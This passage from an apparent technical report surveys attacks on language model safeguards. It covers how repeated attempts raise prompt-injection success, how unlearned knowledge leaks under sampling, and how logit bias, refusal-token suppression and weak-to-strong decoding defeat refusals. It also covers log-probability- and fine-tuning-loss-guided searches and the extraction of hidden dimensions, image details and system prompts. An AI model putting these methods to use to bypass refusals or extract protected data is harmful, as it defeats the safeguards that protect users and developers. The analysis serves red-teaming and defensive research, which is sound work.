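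Attackers also learn from failure, which breaks the assumption that every try has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that use earlier answers to improve the next prompt, and Biroli excludes GCG and PAIR for the same reason. Even switching between fixed attacks changes how the success rate grows with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that ADV-LLM did better than random text changes on a single try, but the random changes overtook it by 15 tries and were far ahead by 1,000. An attacker who used both could do at least as well as the better one at every stage, with about twice as many tries.

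### Which developers report several attempts

Readers can estimate how risk grows with repeated tries only if the developer publishes attack success rates for more than one number of tries. In 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, file or other text the model reads.

| Developer | Document or model | Success by number of attempts |
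|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Yes: 1, 10 and 100 on one benchmark; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | No, a single score |
| Google | Gemini 3 models | No published injection test |
| Meta | Llama | No |

All four companies may report more for later models. Anthropic has continued the practice. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

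An attack can succeed much more often over several attempts than a single-attempt score suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attack were equally likely to succeed in every case, it would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100, so here too some cases are much harder than others.

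These three figures also allow a rough forecast. The share of cases in which no attempt had succeeded fell roughly as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.16 between one and ten attempts and about 0.25 between ten and 100. If the exponent stayed at 0.25, the success rate would reach about 79% after 1,000 attempts. If the exponent kept growing, the rate would be higher.

The setting a model works in matters at least as much as the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

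### Knowledge that returns under sampling

Testers face the same problem with unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous biology. Developers usually check the result with greedy decoding. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The knowledge seemed to be gone under greedy decoding but still appeared in sampled answers.

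They propose reporting an upper limit on the chance of a leak instead of a single answer. If $n$ sampled answers contain no leak, one can be 95% confident that the chance per answer is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the upper limit on the chance of a leak per answer is about 0.29%. Unlike a power-law forecast, this limit needs no assumption about the hardest cases, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. At that rate, the next 1,000 answers would still include at least one leak about 95% of the time. For 38% of the Harry Potter questions, the limit was above 10%.

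In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leaks accumulate. They trained a small Llama model on facts about invented authors, applied several unlearning methods and drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. The table shows how often at least one answer contained the fact, according to an automatic check. NPO is a widely used unlearning method that trains the model away from the known answers.

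| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The fourth row is a baseline for the others. A model that never saw the facts still appears to leak 62% of them within 128 answers, because it gets many guesses and the automatic check makes mistakes. On another benchmark, a model that had never seen the source article correctly answered, within 64 tries, that 669 replaced 666 on a Polish bus route. Only the 12 points by which NPO exceeds the baseline are good evidence of remaining knowledge, and a tester without the baseline would greatly overestimate the leak.

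Scholten and colleagues designed the entropy penalty to make the model's answers to these questions less varied, so that sampling would reveal less. It worked in their tests on a different model, but here it did slightly worse than NPO alone.

RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples answers during training and adds any leaked answers to the material to be forgotten. A model trained this way scores far below one that never saw the facts, which would still make some lucky guesses. The low score is good for keeping the facts hidden, but the model has probably learned to avoid these questions or their correct answers rather than forgotten the facts.

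Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that top-p mattered more than temperature. With a top-p of 0.2, leaks stayed nearly constant as they drew more answers, even at temperature 1, whereas with no top-p cut-off, leaks accumulated even at temperature 0.2. The first word of a forgotten fact is often unlikely enough for a strict top-p to remove it, but once the model has sampled that word, it tends to complete the fact with high confidence, much as it does a harmful answer after a compliant start. Similarly, in tests on hazardous biology, a model unlearned with a method called RMU leaked almost nothing when temperature and top-p were both 0.2, but leaked more with each additional answer when both were 1.

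## What changes when users can raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens?

A user who can change the probabilities of individual tokens can make the start of a compliant answer more likely than the start of a refusal. Changing the temperature can't do this. On open-weight models, researchers have used this control to raise attack success rates from almost zero to about 90% or more. The evidence for hosted models is old and limited, and some of the newest ones don't accept the settings these methods require.

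### Changing the order of the tokens

Changing the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, but a bias can change that order. In the three-token example, the refusal has a logit of 5 and the compliant start has a logit of 1, so adding a bias of slightly more than 4 to the compliant start puts it first.

A bias can also make cautious settings favour compliance over refusal, because low temperatures and tight cut-offs favour whichever token ranks first. If the user adds 6 to the compliant start's logit, raising it to 7, the compliant start has a probability of 71.5% at temperature 2, 88.0% at temperature 1 and 98.2% at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding then always picks it, and at temperature 0.5 a top-p of 0.9 now removes the refusal.

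An API's logit bias adds the same number to a token's logit throughout the answer. People who run an open-weight model can change the logits differently at each step. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, write this as

$$z'_t = A(z_t, x_{<t}, p)$$

where $z_t$ holds the logits at step $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $p$ is the prompt and $A$ is any rule the user chooses. Most published results come from this more flexible kind of control.

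### Fewer refusals and more compliant starts

The simplest rules raise or lower the logits of chosen words. A user can lower the logits of words typical of refusals, or raise the logits of words that open a compliant answer and rely on shallow alignment to keep the rest of the answer compliant. Both methods require access to the logits before the software samples each token, but no gradients, training or second model. The attack survey *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes logit-based methods as needing only partial access to a model's internals, less than gradient-based attacks or retraining need.

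Forcing a model to begin its answer with compliant words is often not enough to make it comply, because it can still refuse in the next sentence. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test on Llama 2 in which this method succeeded only 33% of the time.

Rachidy and colleagues applied both changes at once, so that the model would start by complying and then be less likely to refuse partway through. They tested three small open-weight models on the 520 requests in AdvBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

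| Model | Request alone | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 6.2% | 89.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 36.2% | 94.7% |

The two changes weren't tested separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes. The gap between 33% and 92.6% on Llama 2 models suggests that suppressing refusals matters a lot, but different researchers ran the two tests and may have used different judges and requests.

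On Llama 2 7B, the training by Qi and colleagues that teaches a model to recover from a harmful start lowered the attack's success rate only to 59.4%. The model learns to return to a refusal, but a user who suppresses refusals throughout the answer suppresses that one too. Rachidy and colleagues instead trained models to answer a harmless question on a related subject, which lowered the rates to between 9% and 35%.

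The 90% figures probably overstate what an attacker would get, because the judge counted an answer as a success if it contained any harmful content, however poor. In one published example, Llama 2 was asked for a fake news article about a political candidate. Because the forced opening introduced a list of steps, the model gave rambling, misspelled advice on how to invent and spread such a story, and the part shown contains no article.

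Refusal words are also an unreliable sign of a refusal. When Mistral received the requests without interference, 93.3% of its answers contained refusal language, yet the judge rated 36.2% harmful, so at least 29% had both. Either the model often objected and then helped anyway, or the phrase list or the judge was too broad. If the model was objecting and then helping, suppressing the words would mostly remove disclaimers from answers that were already harmful.

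Developers sometimes have a harmless reason to weaken refusals, since models also decline safe requests that contain alarming words. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three remedies on four Llama models. The one that most increased compliance with unsafe requests made the model pay less attention to the words that had triggered the refusal and mildly lowered their logits. The test combined these two changes, so the lower logits may account for only part of the increase, but the result shows that a well-meant adjustment can weaken refusals a developer wants to keep.

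### Estimating the effect of safety training from smaller models

A different approach adjusts the probabilities of all tokens at once, and nobody has to choose words. It starts from a simple way of describing what safety training did to a model. For a token $v$ at some point in an answer,

$$\log p_{\text{safe}}(v) = \log p_{\text{before}}(v) + s(v)$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$ are the token's probabilities before and after safety training, and $s(v)$ is the shift between them. After a harmful request, the shift is strongly negative for tokens that begin a compliant answer. After a harmless one, it should be close to zero.

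This is always true by definition, but it becomes useful to an attacker if the shift is similar in large and small models of the same family. An attacker with two versions of a small model, one that refuses and one that doesn't, can use the difference between them to estimate the shift in the large model and then partly cancel it. This requires the large model's log-probabilities at every step, control over which token comes next, and small models that split text into the same tokens as the large one. The idea originated in 2021, when researchers combined models in a similar way to make text less toxic.

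Zhao and colleagues tested it on five open-weight models, mostly with small models of 7 billion parameters. These are their results on AdvBench:

| Large model | Unmodified | Combined with small models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100% |

Only the two Llama 2 models initially refused reliably, so they provide nearly all the evidence. A model with only 1.3 billion parameters was enough to reach a 74.0% success rate on the 70B model.

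Two attacks with nearly equal success rates produced answers that differed widely in harmfulness. On MaliciousInstruct, picking the best temperature worked on 99% of the requests to the 70B model, and combining the 70B model with small models worked on 100%. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of the answers at 2.49 for the temperature method and 4.22 for the combination, compared with 1.00 for the unmodified model. The small unsafe model alone scored 3.66, so the large model evidently added to the harmfulness of the combination's answers.

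Shallow alignment helps explain why such a small model can have this effect. Zhao and colleagues compared safe and unsafe versions of Llama 2 over the course of harmful answers and found, as Qi and colleagues did, that the two versions differed most on the first tokens and gradually less after that. The correction therefore shrinks as the answer goes on, and the large model generates most of the text with little adjustment.

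Much of the method's 99% success rate seems to come from adding a trained tendency to comply, not just from reversing safety training. In most of the tests, the unsafe small model was a safety-trained one that the researchers had retrained to answer harmful questions. When they instead used the base model, which had never had safety training, the success rate on AdvBench was only 39.8% for the 13B model and 35.7% for the 70B. If the method worked purely by undoing safety training, the base model should have been the natural choice.

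### What the calibration theory adds

In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) ask when this kind of correction should work. They treat a language model as a forecaster of the next token, and safety training as distorting its forecasts of the text it would have written before that training. They stress that this is a modelling choice, not a claim about what safety training is.

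The theory assumes that the small unsafe model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a token a probability of 30%, the token would have come next 30% of the time in text from before safety training. It also assumes that the small safe model predicts the large one correctly on average. Under these assumptions, Lu and colleagues proved a guaranteed improvement. With the usual logarithmic loss, it is

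$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{combined}}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{small, unsafe}} \,\|\, p_{\text{small, safe}}\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, the negative log-probability that a forecaster assigned to the token that would have come next before safety training. The left side is the average improvement over the large safe model, and the right side is the average KL divergence between the two small models. The guaranteed improvement grows with this divergence and is zero where the small models' predictions match. This is consistent with the correction mattering mainly at the start of an answer.

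Real models won't meet these assumptions exactly, but Lu and colleagues also proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the small models become worse stand-ins. The guarantee applies to next-token prediction averaged over many contexts, so it doesn't ensure that any particular request will get a harmful answer, or a correct one.

Lu and colleagues measured correctness using mathematics as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Other researchers had trained a 70B Llama model to refuse mathematics, and Lu and colleagues tried to recover its ability with the help of 8B models. The table shows the share of competition problems each model answered correctly, counting refusals as wrong.

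| Difficulty | Small model alone | Large model without refusal training | Large refusing model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 70% | 79% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 52% | 55% |
| Level 5 | 10% | 22% | 19% |

The corrected model did much better than the small one, so the method recovered the large model's own ability. This is stronger evidence than a harm score, because anyone can check the answer to a maths problem. The 79% is suspiciously high, though. Lu and colleagues suggest that corrected models can look better than the original because they fail to answer the hardest problems, but that can't explain the 79%, which was calculated with every unanswered problem marked wrong. The two columns may not come from fully comparable tests.

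The conditions were also favourable. The small refusing model had the same kind of training as the large one, on one narrow subject, so its shift was probably a very good estimate of the large model's shift. The estimate may be worse for real safety training, which covers many subjects and which a developer may carry out differently for models of different sizes.

A test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, was harder. Directly correcting the log-probabilities is the best possible rule under the theory's assumptions, but its success rate on harmful requests stayed below 30%. Only a modified rule that handles very unlikely tokens more cautiously did better. Lu and colleagues argue that noise in tiny probabilities spoils the direct correction. Another possible reason is that the shift in gpt-oss-120b differs more from the shift in the smaller model of the same family. Their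 results don't separate the two explanations.

Even the modified rule only matched the success rate of the small unsafe model, so an attacker who only wanted an answer could have used the small model alone. Adding the large model would be worthwhile only if its answers were better.

### How much of this works on hosted models?

OpenAI limits each logit bias to between −100 and 100, which offers almost no protection, because a bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about $10^{43}$. A much tighter limit would help. With a maximum bias of 1, a user in the three-token example could raise the compliant start's probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, or to 11.7% by also lowering the refusal's logit by 1. OpenAI's API reference lists no maximum number of biased tokens. Such a maximum would do more to stop users from suppressing refusals, which have many possible wordings, than to stop them from forcing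 a compliant start, which may need only one biased token.

Refusals are harder to block than a single word because a model can phrase them in many more ways. Even with one word, OpenAI warns on its help page about logit bias that a user who gives "time" a bias of −100 may still see it with different capitalization or spelled out in smaller tokens. The model may also use a synonym, such as "saucepan" when the user discourages "pot" in a sentence about making soup. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* that blocking negative words in general also damages the answer, since harmful answers contain them too.

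A bias that raises a word's probability stays in place after the word has appeared, so the model can keep repeating it. OpenAI advises users to choose a smaller value if this happens, and its example uses a bias of only 5. A user of an open-weight model can stop changing the probabilities once the answer has begun.

A model that starts to comply may drift into a useless answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked about laundering money gives advice on separating whites from colours and treating stains. Vendors can check the finished text with a separate filter, which works regardless of how the user influenced the choice of tokens.

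Few researchers have tested direct control of tokens on hosted models. Zhang and colleagues tested three commercial models and seven open ones in 2023, when many commercial APIs returned the token probabilities their method relied on. Zhao and colleagues say their method could work on closed models in theory, but they have not verified this. Wu and colleagues expect logit-based methods to be less effective when an API returns only text.

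Recent APIs make these tests harder still. By 2025, Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, listed logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported for its reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users must remove log-probabilities from a request whenever reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Without log-probabilities, users cannot combine GPT-6 Astra with smaller models as Zhao and colleagues did. The guide doesn't mention logit bias.

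An API may accept a setting but ignore it, which can mislead testers. In 2025, Anthropic's interface for running software written for OpenAI's API on Claude ignored logit bias settings. Most unsupported settings still produce no error, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. A tester who sent a request with a logit bias this way and got an ordinary refusal might conclude that Claude had resisted the attack, even though the bias never reached the model.

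Researchers have also used logit bias to recover logits that an API was meant to hide. Attackers who lack these controls still have many alternatives. Most published jailbreaks work through the prompt and need only the model's answers, according to *SoK* (2026).

### What these methods add when the weights are public

All the success rates above come from open-weight models, whose users could also remove the refusals by retraining. On Llama 2 13B, Zhao and colleagues found that retraining had a success rate of 93.7% on AdvBench and 98.0% on MaliciousInstruct, compared with 99.4% and 99.0% for the combination with small models. For Vicuna, the retrained model's answers to AdvBench had a slightly higher harm score than the combination's. Changing probabilities during generation therefore adds little to what an attacker can already do by retraining.

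The main difference is in the resources needed. Retraining a 70B model takes a lot of hardware, while running two 7B models beside it adds only about 20% to the computation for each answer. The small unsafe model still has to come from somewhere, but about 100 harmful examples can be enough to remove most of a model's safety training, and someone may already have published one. Lu and colleagues used ready-made unsafe models for both of their harmful-request tests. Suppressing refusals and forcing a compliant start take even fewer resources, since they need no training or extra model.

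The safety of smaller models in the same family therefore also matters to a developer about to release a large model's weights. If one of the smaller models is already public and someone has removed its refusals, an attacker may be able to use it to weaken the large model's refusals the day it is released, without training anything.

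## What do returned log-probabilities give away?

Log-probabilities can help an attacker find a prompt that a model won't refuse, because they show how close the model came to complying even when every answer is a refusal. They can also reveal a hosted model's size, some of its parameters, and details of the input that the answer never mentions. Those leaks matter for trade secrets and privacy but do little to help an attacker get past refusals.

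### How a log-probability guides an attack

Log-probabilities can show an attacker that a change to a prompt made the model more likely to comply, even if it still refuses. Suppose an attacker adds some text to a harmful request, and the model refuses both the first version and a revised one. The log-probability of a compliant first token may have risen from −12 to −9 between the two versions, which means that its probability went from about 1 in 163,000 to about 1 in 8,100. An attacker who sees log-probabilities can detect this with one request for each version, whereas detecting it by sampling would take many thousands of answers.

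An attacker can therefore improve a prompt in small steps, keeping each change that raises the log-probability and undoing the others. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested this on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They wrote a template of fixed jailbreak instructions to place around each request, then used random changes to find text to add to it. This search needs no gradients or second model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and only those it gave its highest score counted as successes.

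| Model | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (revised template) | 72% | 100% |

Most of these searches began with text that had already worked on an easier request. Starting from such text made a large difference for Llama 2 7B, where searches from scratch succeeded on only 50% of the requests.

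The table can't show how much of the gain came from the log-probabilities. Each search could try up to 10,000 changes, and random changes sometimes succeed without a score to guide them, as in the Best-of-N experiments. A fair comparison would give an unguided search the same number of tries.

A good score also doesn't always make up for a bad starting template. With the original template, GPT-4o refused every request, and searching raised the success rate very little. Searching also helped little on R2D2, an open model trained to resist attacks that add text to a request, where the success rate rose from 8% to 12%. A different template, which included an example of a harmful answer, reached 90% on R2D2 before any search.

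OpenAI's API made the search harder in two ways. It returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the template first had to bring the start of a compliant answer into the top 20. The returned values also varied between identical API calls, even at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed, so a change that made the attack worse could look like an improvement, or the reverse. The search still worked on nearly every request, so noise of this size slows an attacker down but offers little protection.

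Anthropic didn't return log-probabilities for Claude, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run the search on it directly and reused text they had found by searching on GPT-4. This worked on all requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. Withholding log-probabilities seems to have protected some Claude models from this attack, while others could still be attacked with text found through a competitor's API. Prefilling the answer had a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tested, although that figure includes some Claude 2.1 answers that GPT-4 wrongly counted as harmful.

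All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and even an answer with the judge's top score may be of little use to an attacker. The results are still good evidence that log-probabilities can guide a search on a hosted model, but they don't show how well the method would work on current models.

### When another number does the same job

A vendor can withhold log-probabilities and still expose a number that works almost as well. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found in *Fun-tuning* that the training loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini is such a number. Customers upload prompts with the answers they want, and the service trains a copy of the model on them. It reports the loss for each training step, which is higher when the model assigns the desired answer a lower probability.

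Normally the loss falls as the model learns. But a customer could set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, so close to zero that the model hardly changed. The loss then described the original model. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, the researchers' experiments suggested that it was roughly

$$L(x, y) \approx K(x) - \log P(y \mid x)$$

where $K(x)$ is an unknown amount that depends only on the prompt. If $K$ were the same for every prompt, the loss would rank prompts exactly as the log-probability does. It isn't, and an attacker is comparing different prompts, so $K$ adds noise. This matters little when the desired answer is long, because the log-probability is then much larger than $K$. When the answer was short, the prompt with the lowest loss was often not the best one, but it was usually among the best few.

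Labunets and colleagues used the loss to strengthen prompt injections. They took 40 of these hidden instructions from PurpleLlama, a benchmark from Meta, and searched for text to put before and after each one. They also ran the same search with random numbers in place of the loss, the comparison that Andriushchenko and colleagues did not include.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
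| Original injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search guided by the loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The loss accounts for a little over half of the improvement on each model, and the rest comes from things that both searches shared. Each search ran for 45 rounds, and the result for an injection was its success rate in the best round, so even useless changes had many chances to look good. For 15 of the 40 injections, both searches also began with an added phrase that made the instruction clearer.

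The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers tried the injections strengthened on Gemini 1.5 Flash against other Gemini models. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, the injections found with the loss succeeded 89.0% of the time and those found with random numbers 85.5%. The loss seems to have helped the search mainly by fitting the text to one model. This isn't a general rule, because injections developed on Gemini 1.0 Pro kept more of their advantage on some models.

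The attack cost less than $10 in total because fine-tuning was free at the time. Strengthening one injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash, although an attacker could work on several at once. In April 2025, after a report from the researchers, Google restricted the settings that the attack relied on.

These results cover injected instructions, not refused requests. A model that follows an injection might also do the task for a legitimate user, and may only have misidentified whose instructions to follow. In principle, though, an attacker can use the loss to score any text they want the model to write, including the start of a harmful answer. A vendor that hides log-probabilities to prevent guided searches would also have to check its fine-tuning service.

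### Why the logits reveal the model's size

Before a model calculates its logits, it condenses everything it has read into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, $d$. The model's last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the hidden state $h$ gives the logits:

$$z = Wh$$

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden dimension. In one size of LLaMA, 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits, so the logits can't all vary independently.

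A tiny model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 shows the effect:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third logit equals the sum of the first two, whatever the hidden state is. Someone who can see the logits but not the matrix could discover this by sending different prompts. Suppose the second prompt gives the logits (−1, 2, 1) and the third gives (5, 4, 9). The third list equals the second plus twice the first. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, so the hidden dimension is 2.

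The same method works on a real model. If an attacker collects the logits from $n$ prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$, then

$$Q = WH$$

where the columns of $H$ are the $n$ hidden states. The rank of $Q$, which is the number of columns that aren't combinations of the others, can't exceed $d$. It grows with each new prompt until it reaches $d$ and then stops. Rounding errors make every column look slightly new, so in practice researchers look for the point where the new contribution suddenly becomes tiny.

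Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits here, because the gaps between tokens are the same in both.

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models, where they could check the result. They found the hidden dimension to within 1 for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

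OpenAI's API returned only a few log-probabilities per position, but it let users set a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to lift chosen tokens into the returned list, then subtracted it. If each request returns five log-probabilities, one serves as a reference and the other four are new, so a complete list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests. Finding only the hidden dimension $d$ takes far fewer, because slightly more than $d$ tokens are enough.

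With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions they found were correct, and asked them not to publish the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
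| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, they also recovered the last layer itself, with very small errors, but only up to an unknown $d \times d$ matrix, because many pairs of $W$ and $h$ give identical logits. In the tiny model, doubling every entry of $W$ and halving every entry of $h$ would change nothing a user could see. The recovered matrix therefore produces the same range of possible outputs as the real one, but its entries aren't the model's actual parameters.

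The last layer is also a small part of a model, with about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total, in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, which aren't simple matrix multiplications, and knew of "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the last one. Knowing the last layer might make some future attack easier, but none of their experiments used it to weaken a model's refusals.

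Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the estimate too high. Since most known models with that dimension have about 7 billion parameters, they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used a similar number of parameters for each token.

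This guess is much less certain than the measurement it is based on. About 500 of the outputs, or 8%, would have to be faulty to raise the measurement from 4,096 to 4,600. Developers also often choose other dimensions, such as the 1,536 of babbage-002 and the 5,120 and 6,656 of two LLaMA models. Even if the dimension is right, the number of parameters also depends on how many layers the model has and how it uses them.

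Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of these methods outweighed the harm to vendors, partly because the methods let customers detect unannounced changes to a model.

### Recovering logits without seeing any probabilities

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, but hiding the log-probabilities isn't enough if users can still set a bias. A user can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token over its first choice, and the bias needed is the gap between their logits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their best method of this kind needs about 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returns five log-probabilities. That is about 15 times as many requests, which is inconvenient but still feasible for a small model.

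In exact arithmetic, someone who uses a bias this way would learn only the gaps between logits, because adding 10 to every logit would leave all the gaps and probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding in real computers also reveals the logits' actual values. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the result of adding a bias depends slightly on how large the original logit was.

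An attacker who sees only which token the model picks can recover a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 requests. This result depends on some assumptions about the arithmetic, including that the attacker knows a range containing the logits. An attacker who already knows the gaps between logits can then work out all the others. In tests on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the method succeeded on all 128 inputs in each of three popular inference programs.

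An API that hides every probability but lets users set a logit bias can thus reveal a quantity that even a full list of log-probabilities doesn't contain. That quantity doesn't affect which token the model samples, so it probably wouldn't help anyone get past a refusal.

### What the logits reveal about an image

The logits depend on the hidden state, which depends on everything in the input. The log-probabilities returned with a one-word answer can therefore contain much more information than the word.

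Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this in three open models that accept images: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and LLaVA 1.6 7B. They showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether the picture contained a certain object. Some pictures were photographs, and others were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes. They then trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of their inputs) to predict other facts about the picture from the logits of that word.

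The table shows how often the probes for Llama were right about the object in the question, in generated scenes that contained it. The accuracies weight each possible value equally.

| What the probe could use | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% | 37% | 51% | 55% |
| The 20 likeliest tokens in each answer | 36% | 62% | 60% | 66% |
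| Logits of about 80 tokens | 75% | 98% | 65% | 72% |
| The best hidden state | 78% | 100% | 78% | 83% |

Probes recover almost nothing beyond the answer from the logits of "yes" and "no", but from about 80 logits they recover colour and shape nearly as well as from the hidden state. When the probes were limited to 20 tokens, to imitate what several commercial APIs return, they still did better than guessing on all three models, identifying colour with 48% accuracy on Qwen and 56% on LLaVA.

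The high figures for shape and colour are less alarming than they look, because every question about these scenes named the object's shape and many named its colour, so the probes could succeed partly by recovering the question. When Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the properties a question had named from those it hadn't, the probes did better on the named ones but still beat guessing on the others. The result for unnamed properties is better evidence that logits reveal details nobody asked about.

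Far less leaked about the rest of the picture. With only the 20 most likely tokens, the probes were right about the colours, sizes, materials and shapes of the other objects 50% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The probes were also tested on whether a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else. They were right 92% of the time with several hundred of Qwen's logits, but only 58% of the time under the 20-token limit. The limit therefore protects the background of a picture fairly well, at least from a linear probe that sees one answer.

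An attacker also needs examples to train a probe. The probes began to beat guessing with about 100 queries and improved little beyond about 5,000, and anyone with access to the same model could run that many. It is harder to find a situation where the leak matters, because a user who uploads a picture already knows what is in it. The leak endangers people whose pictures or documents pass through a system that keeps the input private but shows the log-probabilities to someone else, for example in a log file.

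### Recovering hidden text

The system prompt, which users aren't meant to see, may contain a company's instructions or private data. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from log-probabilities. Earlier methods used the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at the first token of the answer. Because the hidden dimension $d$ limits how logits can vary, slightly more than $d$ of them contain the same information as the full list. This smaller input let the researchers use 16 or more tokens of the answer, which helps because details of a prompt sometimes show up only in later tokens.

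Their method recovered 60% of programming prompts word for word from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. The figure was only 22% for Llama 3 Instruct and 5% for a set of more conversational prompts, although the researchers describe their Llama 3 results as preliminary.

The earlier method that recovered 17% used only the text of the model's answers, so hiding log-probabilities would have made recovery much less likely but wouldn't have prevented it. The new method needs several thousand log-probabilities at each position, so an API that returns 20 gives an attacker far too few unless it also allows a logit bias. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes how defenders can also use token probabilities to detect attempts to extract protected text.

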